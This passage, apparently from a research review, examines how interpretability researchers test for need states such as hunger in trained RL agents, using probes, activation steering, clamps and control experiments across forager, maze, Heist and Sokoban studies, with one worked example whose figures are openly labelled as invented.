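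The middle column also shows that the two units don't account for the whole effect. With both units fixed at the same value, arrival still took eight times as long at level 35 as at level 20. If the true level affected behaviour only through those units, the times would have been the same. The gauge feeds into all 40 units, so the level presumably influenced the forager's movements by other routes too.

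The fastest result is the hardest to interpret, because the clamp could have made the forager move straight ahead regardless of its neighbour. The forager started out facing the neighbour and had 40 units to cover at a top speed of half a unit per step, so it needed at least 80 steps. It arrived in 86. The slower arrivals at the other levels fit this explanation less well, but ruling it out would require running the clamp again with the neighbour off to one side, and once more with no neighbour.

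Chaturvedi and colleagues gave every forager its stored resource level as an input, so units 30 and 34 may only pass on the current reading. The experiment does not test whether the units would retain that reading if the input were removed. The researchers show the two units for one training run and note that the size of the effect varies between runs. They tested only one behaviour, so a rule that makes foragers seek company when depleted would explain the results as well as a need state would.

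### Ruling out false positives

An intervention can change behaviour for reasons unrelated to the food level. The edited activations may be unlike any the network produces by itself. Grant and colleagues explain this geometrically. If a network's natural states fill a circle of radius r, combining the horizontal position of the rightmost point with the vertical position of the topmost one gives a point r√2 from the centre. That is about 41% further out than any natural state, although each value occurs naturally on its own. The two-unit clamp has this problem because units 30 and 34 reach 1.0 in a depleted forager, but never while the gauge reads 35.

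The unnatural part of the edited state is harmless if it doesn't affect later parts of the network. But if it triggers a computation that never normally runs, the agent might do what the researcher predicted for the wrong reason.

As a precaution, researchers often measure how far edited activations are from natural ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that its edited activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals and lengths within the natural range. But most pairs of natural activations in that model had a similarity of 0.997 or more, so cosine similarity could hardly have detected a problem. Subtracting the average activation first would make it more sensitive.

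Even a sensitive measure of distance may fail to detect edits that work through an unnatural pathway. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) gave four language models extra pathways that stayed inactive on all the ordinary test sentences but could activate when an edit pushed the network into an unusual state. They therefore knew exactly which successful edits had worked through an added pathway. On one of their two tasks, the distance from the edited activations to their nearest natural neighbours identified these edits worse than chance in all four models.

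Liu and Chen instead test whether an edit's effect depends on abnormal activity in later units. For a forager, a researcher would record the normal range of every later unit on frames where the agent took the same action, then repeat the edit while holding all those units within their ranges. If the effect disappears, it depended on abnormal activity. Liu and Chen's version of this test identified false successes with a ROC-AUC of 0.82 to 1.00 when individual units went out of range. When only the combination of units was abnormal, as in the two-unit clamp, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models, and no version of the test was reliable. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on out-of-range activity, which suggests that the kind of failure this test can detect is uncommon, at least in those models.

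A more ordinary concern is that an edit causes general damage, which can be hard to distinguish from hunger. A forager with scrambled activations may stop waiting in front of food, wander further and pick up more poison, just as a hungry forager would. In *Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability*, for instance, edits to agents' memory or senses reduced their success far more than edits to their energy reading.

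Pushing the units towards both "empty" and "full" helps to distinguish hunger from damage. Damage should make a forager careless in either case, but if the units store a food level, the forager should search more when they are pushed towards "empty" and wait more when they are pushed towards "full". Chaturvedi and colleagues clamped their two units only towards "depleted". Their case would have been considerably stronger if they had also clamped a depleted forager's units to "full" and checked that it stayed away from its neighbour.

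They also used only one clamped value, so they did not measure a dose-response curve. A better experiment would set the internal level to several values, such as 10, 20, 30 and 40, and compare the behaviour at each with that of an unedited agent whose true level had that value. If the two curves match, the edit probably has the same effect as a real change in the level. If behaviour changes only when the edit is several times larger than any natural difference, and then changes abruptly, damage is the more likely explanation. An abrupt change within the natural range would not by itself suggest damage, because a rule with a threshold would also produce one.

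The remaining control is to repeat the edit with several random vectors. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* used five, each similar in length to the real vectors. At the layer where the real vectors succeeded in 98.8% of trials, the random ones succeeded in 27.8% on average, with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points. Some random vectors therefore did very well by chance, and testing only one could have made the real vectors look either unimpressive or uniquely effective.

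*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compares steering directions in language models with three controls. One is a random direction of the same length as the real one. Another is produced by the same procedure as the real direction, but with shuffled labels. The most demanding is a random direction scaled until it disrupts the model's answers to unrelated prompts as much as the real one does. The real directions averaged 0.124 on a measure of movement towards the intended behaviour, while all three controls stayed near zero.

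These controls carry over to foragers with small changes. For the shuffled-label control, a researcher can swap whole satiety records between episodes, which again preserves any relation between satiety and elapsed time. To make random directions as disruptive as the satiety direction, a researcher can choose situations in which real changes in food level do not affect the agent's actions, then scale each random direction until it changes the action probabilities there as much as the satiety direction does. In the 40-unit forager, a researcher could even clamp all 703 pairs of the other 38 units, moving each pair by the same distance as units 30 and 34.

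Results can also differ between agents trained the same way. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, trained recurrent agents on a game in which each turn adds a 0 or a 1 to a string, and chance decides whether the agent or a random process picks the digit. The agent earns a reward if the string ends in 101. To play well, it has to track how much of that pattern is already in place. A linear probe could read this from the agents' activations, although they played far from optimally. Allchin then edited the activations along the decoded direction to see whether the agent switched to the action that suited the edited state. Across five training seeds, it did so in 4% to 47% of cases, compared with 4% to 7% for random directions of equal length. Three of the five agents switched more often than they did under random edits.

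Allchin rightly avoids concluding that those two agents did not use the information, since a direction that can be used to read the stored level accurately may still work poorly for steering behaviour. A researcher who gets a negative result needs some assurance that the method could have detected an effect.

The Doom foragers provide this. Recurrent foragers with the satiety input are known to wait in front of food when nearly full. If a researcher finds their satiety direction and clamps it to 95 at every decision while the true level and the gauge are at 50, these foragers should start waiting. If they do, the method works, and the same clamp is then a fair test on the recurrent foragers without the input. If those foragers walk straight on and eat, their stored satiety does not control waiting, however accurate it is. It could still affect how far they search or whether they risk doubtful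 food, so the researcher should record both during the same runs.

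## Steering goals in maze and puzzle agents

Hunger affects behaviour through goals. A hungry forager has to head for a particular food in a particular place, so a researcher looking for hunger in a network must distinguish hunger from the goals it influences. Researchers have edited such goals in agents that solve mazes and puzzles, where the goal is usually an object, such as a piece of cheese.

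### Surplus keys

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents that stayed competent in new settings but pursued the wrong goal. One agent, drawn as a mouse, learned to reach cheese that was always in the top-right corner of a maze. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still ran to the corner. They also trained mice with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. Mice trained with larger regions found cheese placed elsewhere more often, but location still influenced them until the region was quite large.

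Another of their games involves a resource, keys, which the agent collects in a maze and uses to open chests. Each chest uses up one key, and only opening chests earns reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless.

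The number of keys held is a resource level, like ammunition. Keys mattered during training only for what they opened, so the agent seems to have come to seek a resource for its own sake. The training mazes gave it no reason to do otherwise. Suppose a maze has C chests and the agent has picked up k keys so far. Opening a chest uses up one key and leaves one fewer chest closed, so the number of keys in hand minus the number of closed chests is always k − C. The training mazes had half as many keys as chests, so k could not exceed C/2, and the agent was always at least C/2 keys short. In such a maze, "take every key" and "take keys until there are enough" produce the same behaviour.

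*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) makes the ambiguity explicit by defining a second goal that rewards keys as well as chests. In most mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent with this goal would collect keys earlier than it should but would still open the chests. In most mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests, it would make long detours for keys, so an observer could tell the two goals apart.

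Seeking a resource for its own sake is different from needing it. An agent that needed keys should stop seeking them once it had enough, and this one didn't. It may also have been doing something simpler, such as moving towards anything that looks like a key. The game draws the agent's keys in the top-right corner of the screen, and Langosco and colleagues saw the agent occasionally spend the rest of an episode trying to collect those, with chests still unopened. An agent that represented the display as a count of its keys would have no reason to move towards it.

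A successful probe for the number of keys held would show only that this network had read the count from the display, because the network has no memory and sees one frame at a time. A failed probe near the output would be more informative, because it would suggest that the agent's choices don't depend on how many keys it has. But even a perfect probe couldn't show that the agent pursues keys for their own sake, since an agent that pursues only chests also has a reason to count its keys. To test that, a researcher would have to edit the network's internal count. With one key held, two chests remaining and the count raised to five, an agent that pursues keys only as a means should turn to the chests.

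The actor and critic in these agents share most of their layers, so those layers could also encode the count only for the critic's value estimate. In a third game, CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that the actor and critic can learn different goals. In training, the coin always lay beside a wall at the right-hand end. The value estimate was highest beside that wall, but when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there.

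### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

Mini and colleagues examined the network of one of these maze agents. During its training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right 5 × 5 squares, and reaching it earned 10 points and ended the episode. The network has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, which are 16 × 16 grids laid out roughly like a map of the maze. By looking at these channels, the researchers found eleven whose positive activations moved when the cheese moved.

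The researchers tested what the channels did by replacing their activations with ones from a different maze. They then checked whether the agent's most likely action changed at the fork where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. Across 200 mazes, the action changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mostly, but not entirely, through the cheese's location.

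The single-activation edit used channel 55, one of the eleven. The researchers set one point on its map to +5.5, a value they had tuned on one maze, to draw the mouse to the matching place in the maze. They scored the edit by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves along the shortest path to the target. In 13 × 13 mazes, the score was 0.647 for channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. These scores average over moves and are not success rates. With a 0.647 chance of the right move at every step, the mouse would walk a ten-step path without a mistake 1.3% of the time, though it could still reach the target after a mistake. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

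The edit's success depended heavily on the target's direction. It worked best for targets near the path from the mouse's starting point at the bottom left to the top-right corner. In a reply to a reader of Mini and colleagues' original write-up, one of the researchers guessed that it succeeded about 50% of the time for the top left of large mazes and about 14% for the bottom right. These rough figures agree with the measured decline. The edited mouse was still more likely to reach distant targets than the unedited mouse. The edit seems to have added to the mouse's existing preference for the corner without replacing it.

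The team also made a "cheese vector" by running the network on a maze with the mouse at its starting square, once with the cheese and once without, and taking the difference in activations. When they subtracted this vector at every step, the mouse became much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the fork. Adding random numbers of similar size made its behaviour partly incoherent instead, so general damage doesn't explain the result. Adding the cheese vector had no noticeable effect.

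Subtracting the vector seems mostly to hide cheese at one location, rather than remove the mouse's appetite for it. Mini and colleagues found that a vector made in one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original place, whereas a loss of appetite should apply to cheese anywhere. In many mazes, subtracting the vector had the same effect as deleting the cheese from the picture. Hiding would also explain why adding the vector did nothing, since the mouse could already see the cheese. It is not the full explanation, though, because the vector and the deletion had different effects in a few mazes.

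### Location and strength

A researcher could get a real mouse to cross a room by making it believe there is water on the far side, or by making it thirstier. The first changes where the target seems to be, and the second changes how strongly the mouse pursues it. One successful edit to a trained agent is often not enough to tell which of these has changed. An edit that changes how strongly the agent pursues the target should work wherever the target is, and should be able to make the agent either keener or less keen. It should also change how much the agent will put up with to reach the target, such as how long a detour it will make.

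By these standards, the edits to the cheese channels evidently changed the cheese's apparent location and left the rest of the network to determine how much that location mattered. The clearest sign came when the researchers copied the channels from a maze with its cheese far from the corner. The mouse ignored the implied cheese, just as it often ignored real cheese in such places.

A reader of the original write-up objected that channel 55 might just encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is. Mini and colleagues replied that by "cheese-seeking motivation" they meant whatever part of the computation draws the agent to a place that tracks the cheese, so changing the apparent location counts as changing the motivation. They added that any motivation must eventually break down into parts that don't look like motivation. That is true, but a test for a need state must still distinguish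 changing where the agent believes the cheese is from changing how much the agent needs it.

The best candidate for a change in strength is the "top-right vector" made by Turner, a member of the team. Turner opened a path to the extreme top-right corner of a maze's grid, then subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. The unedited mouse sometimes stopped short of the corner, but it often went all the way after Turner added this vector. In one maze, adding half the vector had a small effect and adding all of it had a strong effect, but adding twenty times the vector made the mouse much more likely to move down or left. The vector often worked in other mazes too. Adding it while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects at once.

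Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks a "priority" for reaching the corner and that the vector raises it. The graded effect fits this, but a location signal that varied in strength could also produce it. Transfer between mazes of the same size would be weak evidence for a priority, because their corners are in the same place. Transfer between sizes is a better test, because small mazes fill only part of the grid and their corners lie elsewhere. When Turner added a small maze's vector in a larger maze, the mouse was drawn towards the middle. The vector may have been pointing to where the small maze's corner had been. Subtracting the vector had no effect, whereas lowering a priority should have made the mouse less interested in the corner. The vector therefore seems more likely to change the apparent layout of the maze than the mouse's desire to reach the corner.

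| Edit | Effect | What probably changed |
|---|---|---|
| Raise one activation in channel 55 | Mouse often heads for the matching place | Location |
| Copy the eleven channels from another maze | Mouse acts as if the cheese were where it was in that maze | Location |
| Subtract the cheese vector | Mouse ignores cheese near one place | Location, by hiding the cheese |
| Set channel 55 to zero | Mouse seeks cheese slightly less in many mazes | Unclear, since a weaker location signal would do the same |
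| Add the top-right vector | Mouse goes further into the corner | Probably location or layout, possibly strength |

How strongly the mouse pursues cheese varies with the layout of the maze. In one maze described by Mini and colleagues, it made a four-square detour for the cheese, while in another it wouldn't make a two-square detour for cheese that lay further from the corner. No resource runs down while the mouse searches, and reaching the cheese ends the episode, so there is no deficit that could rise or fall. The network also has no memory, so for a given picture it computes the same activations whether the mouse has just found cheese in the last maze or has gone a thousand mazes without any. Even a perfect edit to the strength of its cheese-seeking therefore would not have revealed a need state.

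### One goal or several?

Mini and colleagues conclude that the mouse has several goals, which become active in different contexts. They recorded its behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. A statistical model with three distances as inputs predicted whether it would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, against 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was farther from the corner, more steps from the fork, or farther from the fork in a straight line. Straight-line distance shouldn't matter to an agent that is only minimising its steps, so the researchers infer that seeing cheese nearby activates a tendency to seek it.

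The training history also indicates that the mouse learned something about cheese as well as corners, because the cheese could be on any of the squares near the corner and an agent that merely ran to the corner would often have missed it. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a later study of the same network, describes a possible mechanism. In that study, individual components sometimes push the mouse towards the cheese and sometimes towards the corner, and the mouse goes in the direction with the larger total push.

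If the network adds up the attractions of cheese and corner and follows the larger total, this mechanism could be described more simply as one fixed scoring rule with two terms. Such a rule would make the mouse's choices predictable from distances, so the 82.4% accuracy isn't evidence for several goals over one. The evidence that straight-line distance matters is also weak. Leaving it out lowered the accuracy only to 81.7%, and when the researchers fitted the model to 13 networks trained with different cheese regions, the coefficient for straight-line distance was negative in nine, zero in three and positive in one. The mouse also sometimes went to neither the cheese nor the corner, which led Mini and colleagues to drop their early assumption that it had just those two goals.

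It would help to find parts of the network that control one tendency without affecting the other. The cheese and top-right vectors nearly do this, since their effects combine without interfering. But if both vectors mainly change what the mouse perceives in the maze, they show that the network represents cheese and corridors separately, which is less surprising than having separate goals. In either case, "context-dependent" here means dependent on the maze's layout. Unlike an animal, the mouse has no condition of its own, such as hunger, that could also affect its goals.

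### Several keys in a fixed order

Heist, the game that the keys-and-chests maze adapts, has something closer to a changing internal condition. To reach a gem, the agent must collect blue, green and red keys in that order, each of which opens the next lock. Later researchers trained a smaller network, with five convolutional layers, to play Heist, then placed it in a cross-shaped maze with one object in each arm and no locks to block its way. It took the blue key first 93% of the time.

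Unlike the cheese-seeking mouse's network, this one seemed to have no channels reserved for particular targets; the same channels responded to all four objects, at different levels. The researchers tried adding the same number to every activation in a layer. In the last convolutional layer, this changed which key the agent took first without stopping it from navigating. Adding 4.8 made it take the green key first 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it take the red key first 52% of the time.

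In some channels, strongly negative values covered the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit, and they faded as it collected each object. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 at the start to −0.8 near the end. Adding a positive number may have made the early activations resemble those of a later stage, so the agent moved on to the next key. This doesn't explain why subtracting should lead to the red key, or why a positive offset did so in an earlier layer. Some of these offsets also push the activations outside their usual range.

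The signal that fades as the agent collects things probably marks places still worth visiting, although it looks a little like a deficit. When the researchers set the activations in parts of the maze to zero, which is within the normal range, the agent stayed out of those parts, whichever object was there. Editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce this effect. The uniform offsets changed which object the agent went for, but the researchers did not measure how far the agent would go for that object or what it would give up to get it.

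The remaining keys are also visible on the screen, so a network without memory can infer the stage of the game at each step. To test for something more like a need, a researcher could give the agent a supply that runs down and that any key refills. If the same signal grew as the supply fell, while the keys and maze stayed the same, it would be responding to the agent's condition as well as to the map.

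### Plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets. It can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The agents in these studies have recurrent networks that run their layers three times before each move, which gives them some time to compute.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* describes probes that predict, for each square, which way the agent will next push a box off it, if it ever does. Probes on the network's memory did far better than probes on the raw picture of the level, so the network had computed much of its plan internally. The plan also improved when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving.

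Editing the network's activations along the probes' directions could make the agent take a longer route when pushing a box. At the third layer, this succeeded in 80.6% of trials, compared with 4.1% for random directions. At the first layer, it succeeded in 56.2%, compared with 31.5% for random directions, although the probes could decode the plan there too.

These levels were simple and made by hand, but Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used much harder ones in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. Their probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with more than 90% accuracy. Editing what the probe read at one square changed the box's direction as intended in 49% of cases. The figure was 82.5% when they counted an edit as successful if it could produce any of the three alternative directions without an obvious dead end. A probe for the agent's own movements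 predicted fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.72, but edits based on it worked only 7% of the time.

When the researchers stopped forcing a poor plan on the agent, it usually made a better plan and followed it. The edits had changed the agent's route but not its goal. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a representation of how good each plan was and didn't find one.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, later found that particular channels hold the plan directly. For example, a high activation at a square in a "right" channel means that the agent will push a box right when the box reaches that square. Erasing what 59 such channels carried over between steps lowered the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for a random 37 of the plan channels, so the gap was not mainly due to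 the number of channels.

The 2025 paper's conclusion that probes find a predictive representation and not a causal one is too strong for boxes. Editing the channels succeeded 86.3% of the time and editing along the earlier probe succeeded 82.5% of the time, with overlapping margins of error. The gap was much larger for the agent's own movements, at 53.2% against 20.7%.

The channels also show how an agent can appear to have a preference that it doesn't store as a quantity. When two routes compete, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other, and Taufeeque and colleagues compare these activations to estimates of value. But shorter routes don't have stronger activations, even though the agent loses 0.1 points for every step. The network builds routes outward from the boxes and backward from the targets, a few squares at a time, and a short route usually wins because its two ends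 meet sooner. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. A probe for a dislike of long routes could therefore find nothing in an agent that reliably avoids them.

Plan representations therefore show what the agent will do and how, often many steps ahead, which the maze studies could not show. They are still not need states, because a plan for one level is useless in the next and disappears once the agent has carried it out. The number of boxes still off their targets somewhat resembles a deficit, since it falls as the agent works, but it starts at four in every level, only pushing boxes can reduce it, and the agent has no other behaviour for it to affect.

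In an agent with both a need state and a plan, the need state should come before the plan, and the Sokoban experiments suggest how to tell them apart. Suppose a hungry forager is heading to a food patch. If a researcher overwrites its planned route and then stops, the forager should find another way to food, as the Sokoban agent went back to a better plan. If the researcher instead clamps its food level to "full", the forager should stop planning routes to food until the researcher removes the clamp.

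## Testing whether one state works across contexts

If clamping a forager's food level to "empty" makes it set off for an apple tree, the level affects one way of getting food. The two-unit clamp in the evolved foragers showed only this kind of effect, changing one behaviour in one setting. If the agent has a need state, the same internal change should also make it pull a lever in a bare room or use a feeding machine it has only just met. The comparison is fair only if the researcher uses the same direction in every setting. A researcher who fits a new direction in each setting will probably find one that works there, even if the agent has no state shared across them.

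### Fit once, then leave it alone

Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, measure generalisation by fitting a linear decoder on one half of the possible situations and testing it on the other half. They tried this on an artificial input that scrambled five underlying quantities together. The decoders did well on new examples from the half they were trained on, so an ordinary held-out test would have missed that their performance collapsed in the other half.

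For a forager, contexts take the place of the two halves:

1. Choose at least three contexts that differ in how they look and in which action raises the food level.
2. In one of them, fit a probe to read the level and a separate direction to steer it. Fix the layer, the weights and the size of the push before looking at any other context.
3. Apply the probe unchanged in the other contexts.
4. Push the agent towards "empty" while it is well fed, and record how often it chooses food over something else it likes. Push it towards "full" while it is hungry and record the same thing.
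5. Repeat step 4 with random directions, scaled to disrupt the agent's other choices equally.

The third step needs to allow for a constant offset, because a new background shifts many activations at once. A probe might read 20 points too high everywhere in the lever room, for example. If levels are spread evenly from 0 to 100, that error cuts R² to 0.52, although the probe still puts every level in the right order. Reporting the correlation and slope as well helps distinguish a constant offset, which is a minor fault, from a slope near zero, which means that the orchard's code for food is of no use in the lever room.

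In the fourth step, a direction that simply makes the agent walk forward will appear to transfer if the agent walks forward both to get fruit and to reach the lever. To prevent this, the food should be on the left in half of the trials and on the right in the other half, with the alternative on the opposite side.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher trains ten copies each of two forager designs, A and B, using a different random seed for each copy. During training, all learn to eat fruit in an orchard and to pull a lever for food in a grey room. After training, while their food stores are full, they learn that a dispenser also gives food. The researcher derives the steering direction from the orchard alone and scales it to match a 40-point drop in food level. In each trial, the agent chooses between food and a coin. At a food level of 70, it takes the coin about half the time.

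The numbers below are invented. They give the percentage-point rise in the share of trials in which the agent chooses food, with 95% intervals for steering. The last column gives the range that covers 95% of the random directions, which is about the same for both designs.

| Context | A, real drop | A, steering | B, real drop | B, steering | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard | +31 | +27 (21 to 33) | +30 | +28 (22 to 34) | −5 to +6 |
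| Lever room | +26 | +20 (13 to 27) | +25 | +19 (12 to 26) | −6 to +7 |
| New dispenser | +21 | +15 (8 to 22) | +2 | +1 (−4 to 6) | −5 to +5 |

The intervals are based on the spread between copies, because even a thousand choices by one network are evidence about that network only. If the ten effects have a standard deviation of 8.4 points, the 95% interval is 2.26 × 8.4/√10, or about 6 points, either side of the average, where 2.26 is the t-value for ten copies.

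Design A's results support the idea that the agent has a need state. Steering with a direction fitted on fruit makes the agent choose the dispenser, which it had never used while hungry. The effects of steering and of a real drop in the resource level both shrink from one context to the next, but steering produces between 71% and 87% of the real effect in each context.

Design B looks as good as A in the first two rows. It probably has one record of its food level and two conditional rules that use it, neither of which applies to a dispenser. B doesn't respond to the dispenser even after a real drop in food, so the steering direction isn't the cause of the failure. The interval is also narrow enough to exclude an effect as large as A's, whereas an interval from −20 to +22 would have excluded very little.

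If steering B had failed in the lever room while a real drop in food still raised its choices there by 25 points, each context would probably have its own record of the food level, or at least its own route from that record to action. The researcher could check this by fitting a second direction in the lever room and trying it in the orchard.

### Empty fruit, new machines and rival needs

A trained network's weights are fixed, so the agent can learn what the dispenser does only if it has a memory and its training included new objects. Otherwise the researcher has to train it a little more, with the food level held high so that it can't practise using the dispenser while hungry. That extra training could move the steering direction, so the researcher has to repeat the orchard test. An ordinary value-learning agent might also learn only that the dispenser is worth little, which is true when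 the agent is full. A second version of the test, in which the agent gets one meal from the dispenser while hungry, gives such an agent a fairer chance.

Another context keeps the orchard looking the same but makes its fruit useless as food, and gives the agent time to discover this. If the agent has a need state, pushing its internal representation of food level towards "empty" should make it use the lever or explore. A rule that links low food to fruit will instead send it back to the useless fruit, and more often as the push gets stronger. Some of these returns can be habit, which hungry animals have too, so they don't rule out a need state. The test should therefore measure whether the push makes the agent use anything that still provides food more often.

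Making two needs compete can show whether the variable is specific to food. An experimenter can place food on one side, water on the other and a coin in the middle, then steer hunger and thirst separately. If the agent represents the two needs separately, increasing hunger might raise its choice of food from 35% to 60% and lower its choice of water, and increasing thirst should do the reverse. If it has a single variable for "something is running low", steering toward either need would make it take fewer coins without changing its preference between food and water. That would still be a finding, but it would be wrong to call the variable hunger.

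### Networks with a need built in

All of these tests can fail even when a network has a need signal, for example because they target the wrong layer or use too weak an intervention. The method should therefore first succeed on a positive control, a network known to have such a signal. The obvious way to get one is to build the need into the network.

Shuvaev and colleagues built theirs for other purposes, but it would serve well. In their task with four rooms, the agent's motivation is a list of four numbers μ, one each for water, food, sleep and play, and its reward is

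μ₁r₁ + μ₂r₂ + μ₃r₃ + μ₄r₄

where r is 1 for whatever the current room provides and 0 for the rest. The network receives μ along with 36 numbers that mark the agent's square on a 6 × 6 grid. Three layers of 100 units turn these into an estimated value for each of five actions, and the agent takes the highest.

Each need grows by 1 per step up to a cap. An agent that stays in one room earns an average of 0.5 per step, one that shuttles between two rooms earns 1, and one that tours all four rooms earns 10/3 if the cap is at least 9. With a cap of 1, the tour earns 2/3, so shuttling is better. Shuvaev and colleagues trained one network on caps from 1 to 10, with the cap as an extra input. The network switched between these routes as soon as the cap changed.

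They then set the cap to 15, a value the network had not encountered in training. It toured the rooms as before but paused for two extra steps in one of them. The pause lets the needs for the other three rooms grow to 11 before the agent returns, which raises the average reward to 47/14, or 3.36. With a cap of 10, the same pause would have lowered the average to 3.14, so the network had found a route that improved the reward only outside its training range. The extrapolation was incomplete, however, because by the same arithmetic, pausing in all four rooms would have raised the average to 3.4.

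The researchers could also redirect the agent by changing how its needs behaved. When one "smoking" need could climb to 10 and the other three stopped at 1, the trained agent spent most of its time near the smoking room. How long it stayed away between visits depended on how much it discounted later rewards. In a separate task with ten cities joined by roads, the motivation input marked three cities to visit, and the network took the shortest route in 82% of tests. This input is more like a list of destinations than a set of deficits, but in both tasks the researchers could control where the agent went by changing its motivation input.

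A researcher could use the four-room network to check a steering method before trying it elsewhere. They would set the water need to zero and shift the hidden activations in the "thirsty" direction, and the agent should then head for the water room. If it doesn't, the method isn't ready for an agent whose needs are unknown. Shuvaev and colleagues did not steer their network, so nobody yet knows how easily a steering method would pass this test.

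Passing this test would validate the method for steering but not for transfer, because the agent in this task always relieves a need by entering a particular room. A control for transfer should use the same motivation input across several maps where different actions relieve the need. It should also include versions with a weaker signal, for instance by adding noise to the input or showing the needs only on the first step. A method that finds a strong, explicit signal may still miss a weak one, and these versions show where it stops working.

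It also makes sense to build an agent with no shared need state, by training a separate network for each context and joining them with a switch that picks the right one. Each network has its own record of food, so a direction from the orchard network has no meaning in the lever-room network. If the method detects a shared need state in this agent, something is wrong with the controls.

### How far the resemblance to a brain goes

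Shuvaev and colleagues also compared a network with recordings from the ventral pallidum, a brain region involved in motivation. Three mice heard tones that predicted a large or small drop of water, a long or short puff of air, or nothing. Water and air puffs came in separate blocks of trials, and the tone for "nothing" was the same in both. Of 149 neurons, 55 had a higher baseline firing rate in the water blocks and 19 in the air-puff blocks. The other 75 responded in the same direction in both kinds of block.

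The artificial version was a recurrent network with 40 units that learned to predict the upcoming reward. One input represented the tone and another represented the motivation (+1 in water blocks and −1 in air-puff blocks). After training, its units also included two groups with opposite responses, and their baselines shifted with the block. A network with the motivation input fixed at zero still developed the two groups, but their baselines didn't shift.

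The match in baselines is weaker evidence than it looks, because the motivation input was on for the whole trial and reached the units through random weights that training never changed, making some shift close to guaranteed. The control network could not infer which block it was in because each trial was independent of the others. A network with memory across several trials could have inferred the block from recent outcomes. The motivation input is also closer to an expectation about the block than to a deficit, since it switches between reward and punishment, while a mouse's thirst presumably falls slowly as it drinks.

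Firing patterns can be misleading in real brains too. In *Ventral pallidum GABA and glutamate neurons drive approach and avoidance*, Faget, Oriol and colleagues (2024) report that stimulating one cell type in this region makes mice approach and stimulating another makes them avoid. Yet both types became active when the mice approached a reward and when something unpleasant happened. A researcher who looked only at when these cells fire could easily have concluded that they have the same function. The same caution applies to units in a network, which a researcher can stimulate in an afternoon.

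### Several needs in one agent

Built-in needs can be handled by one combined system or several separate ones. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared the two. Its agents moved around a grid with four overlapping resources and had to keep four internal levels at a set point of 5. One design used a single network, rewarded for reducing a drive that combined all four deficits. The other used four networks, each rewarded for only one level. Each of the four received every level as input, and the agent took the action with the highest total value across them. The two designs had about the same number of weights.

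The modular agent settled at its set points sooner than the single network. It also did well with almost no random exploration, while the single network improved with more exploration. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that pursuing one need provides exploration for the others, since a trip for water exposes the food network to places that its own choices wouldn't have led to.

Halfway through training, the fourth level was clamped at 20, far above anything the agents had encountered. The single network lost control of its other three levels and showed no clear recovery, while the modular agent's behavior changed little. This looks like evidence that needs become entangled in a single network but remain separate in a modular one.

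It may be due more to the reward. The combined drive is the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of the deviations. A level stuck at 20 is 15 away from its set point, which permanently adds 15⁴, or 50,625, to that sum. Before the clamp, correcting another level that was off by 1 reduced the drive by 1 if all the other levels were at their set points. With the clamp on, the same correction reduces it by about 0.002. The agents were still learning, so the single network was now learning from a reward that barely changed with its other three needs, while three of the four modules had the same rewards as before. Freezing the weights at the moment of the clamp would separate the two explanations. Dulberg and colleagues didn't probe either design, so the experiment shows that separate needs can work well when someone builds them in, but not how a single network stores them.

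*Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with separate estimates of hunger, thirst and suffocation, plus a fourth channel that never changes and serves as a control. Suffocation gets worse while the agent stands on water, so drinking and breathing compete. The agent can't sense all four channels well at once, because its probabilities of reading each one correctly can add up to at most 2.6. That allows 65% on all four, or 90% on one and about 57% on the others.

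At each step the agent converts its estimates to a common scale,

need = (full level − current level) / full level

and gives the 90% to whichever is highest. Across 11 maps, it survived to the end of 41.4% of its 60-step episodes, against 19.9% for an agent that spread its attention evenly. An agent that attended to its *least* pressing need did worse than the even one, so the benefit came from following need and not from concentrating on something. The agent used this attention in planning as well as in sensing, and withholding it from the planner removed about half of the gain.

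These needs are separate, but they share a scale and compete for the agent's attention. If thirst is at 0.7, steering hunger from 0.2 to 0.5 leaves the agent's attention on thirst, so the steering could look weak until hunger passes 0.7. A researcher should therefore test each steering intervention at several levels of the competing need before concluding that it doesn't work.

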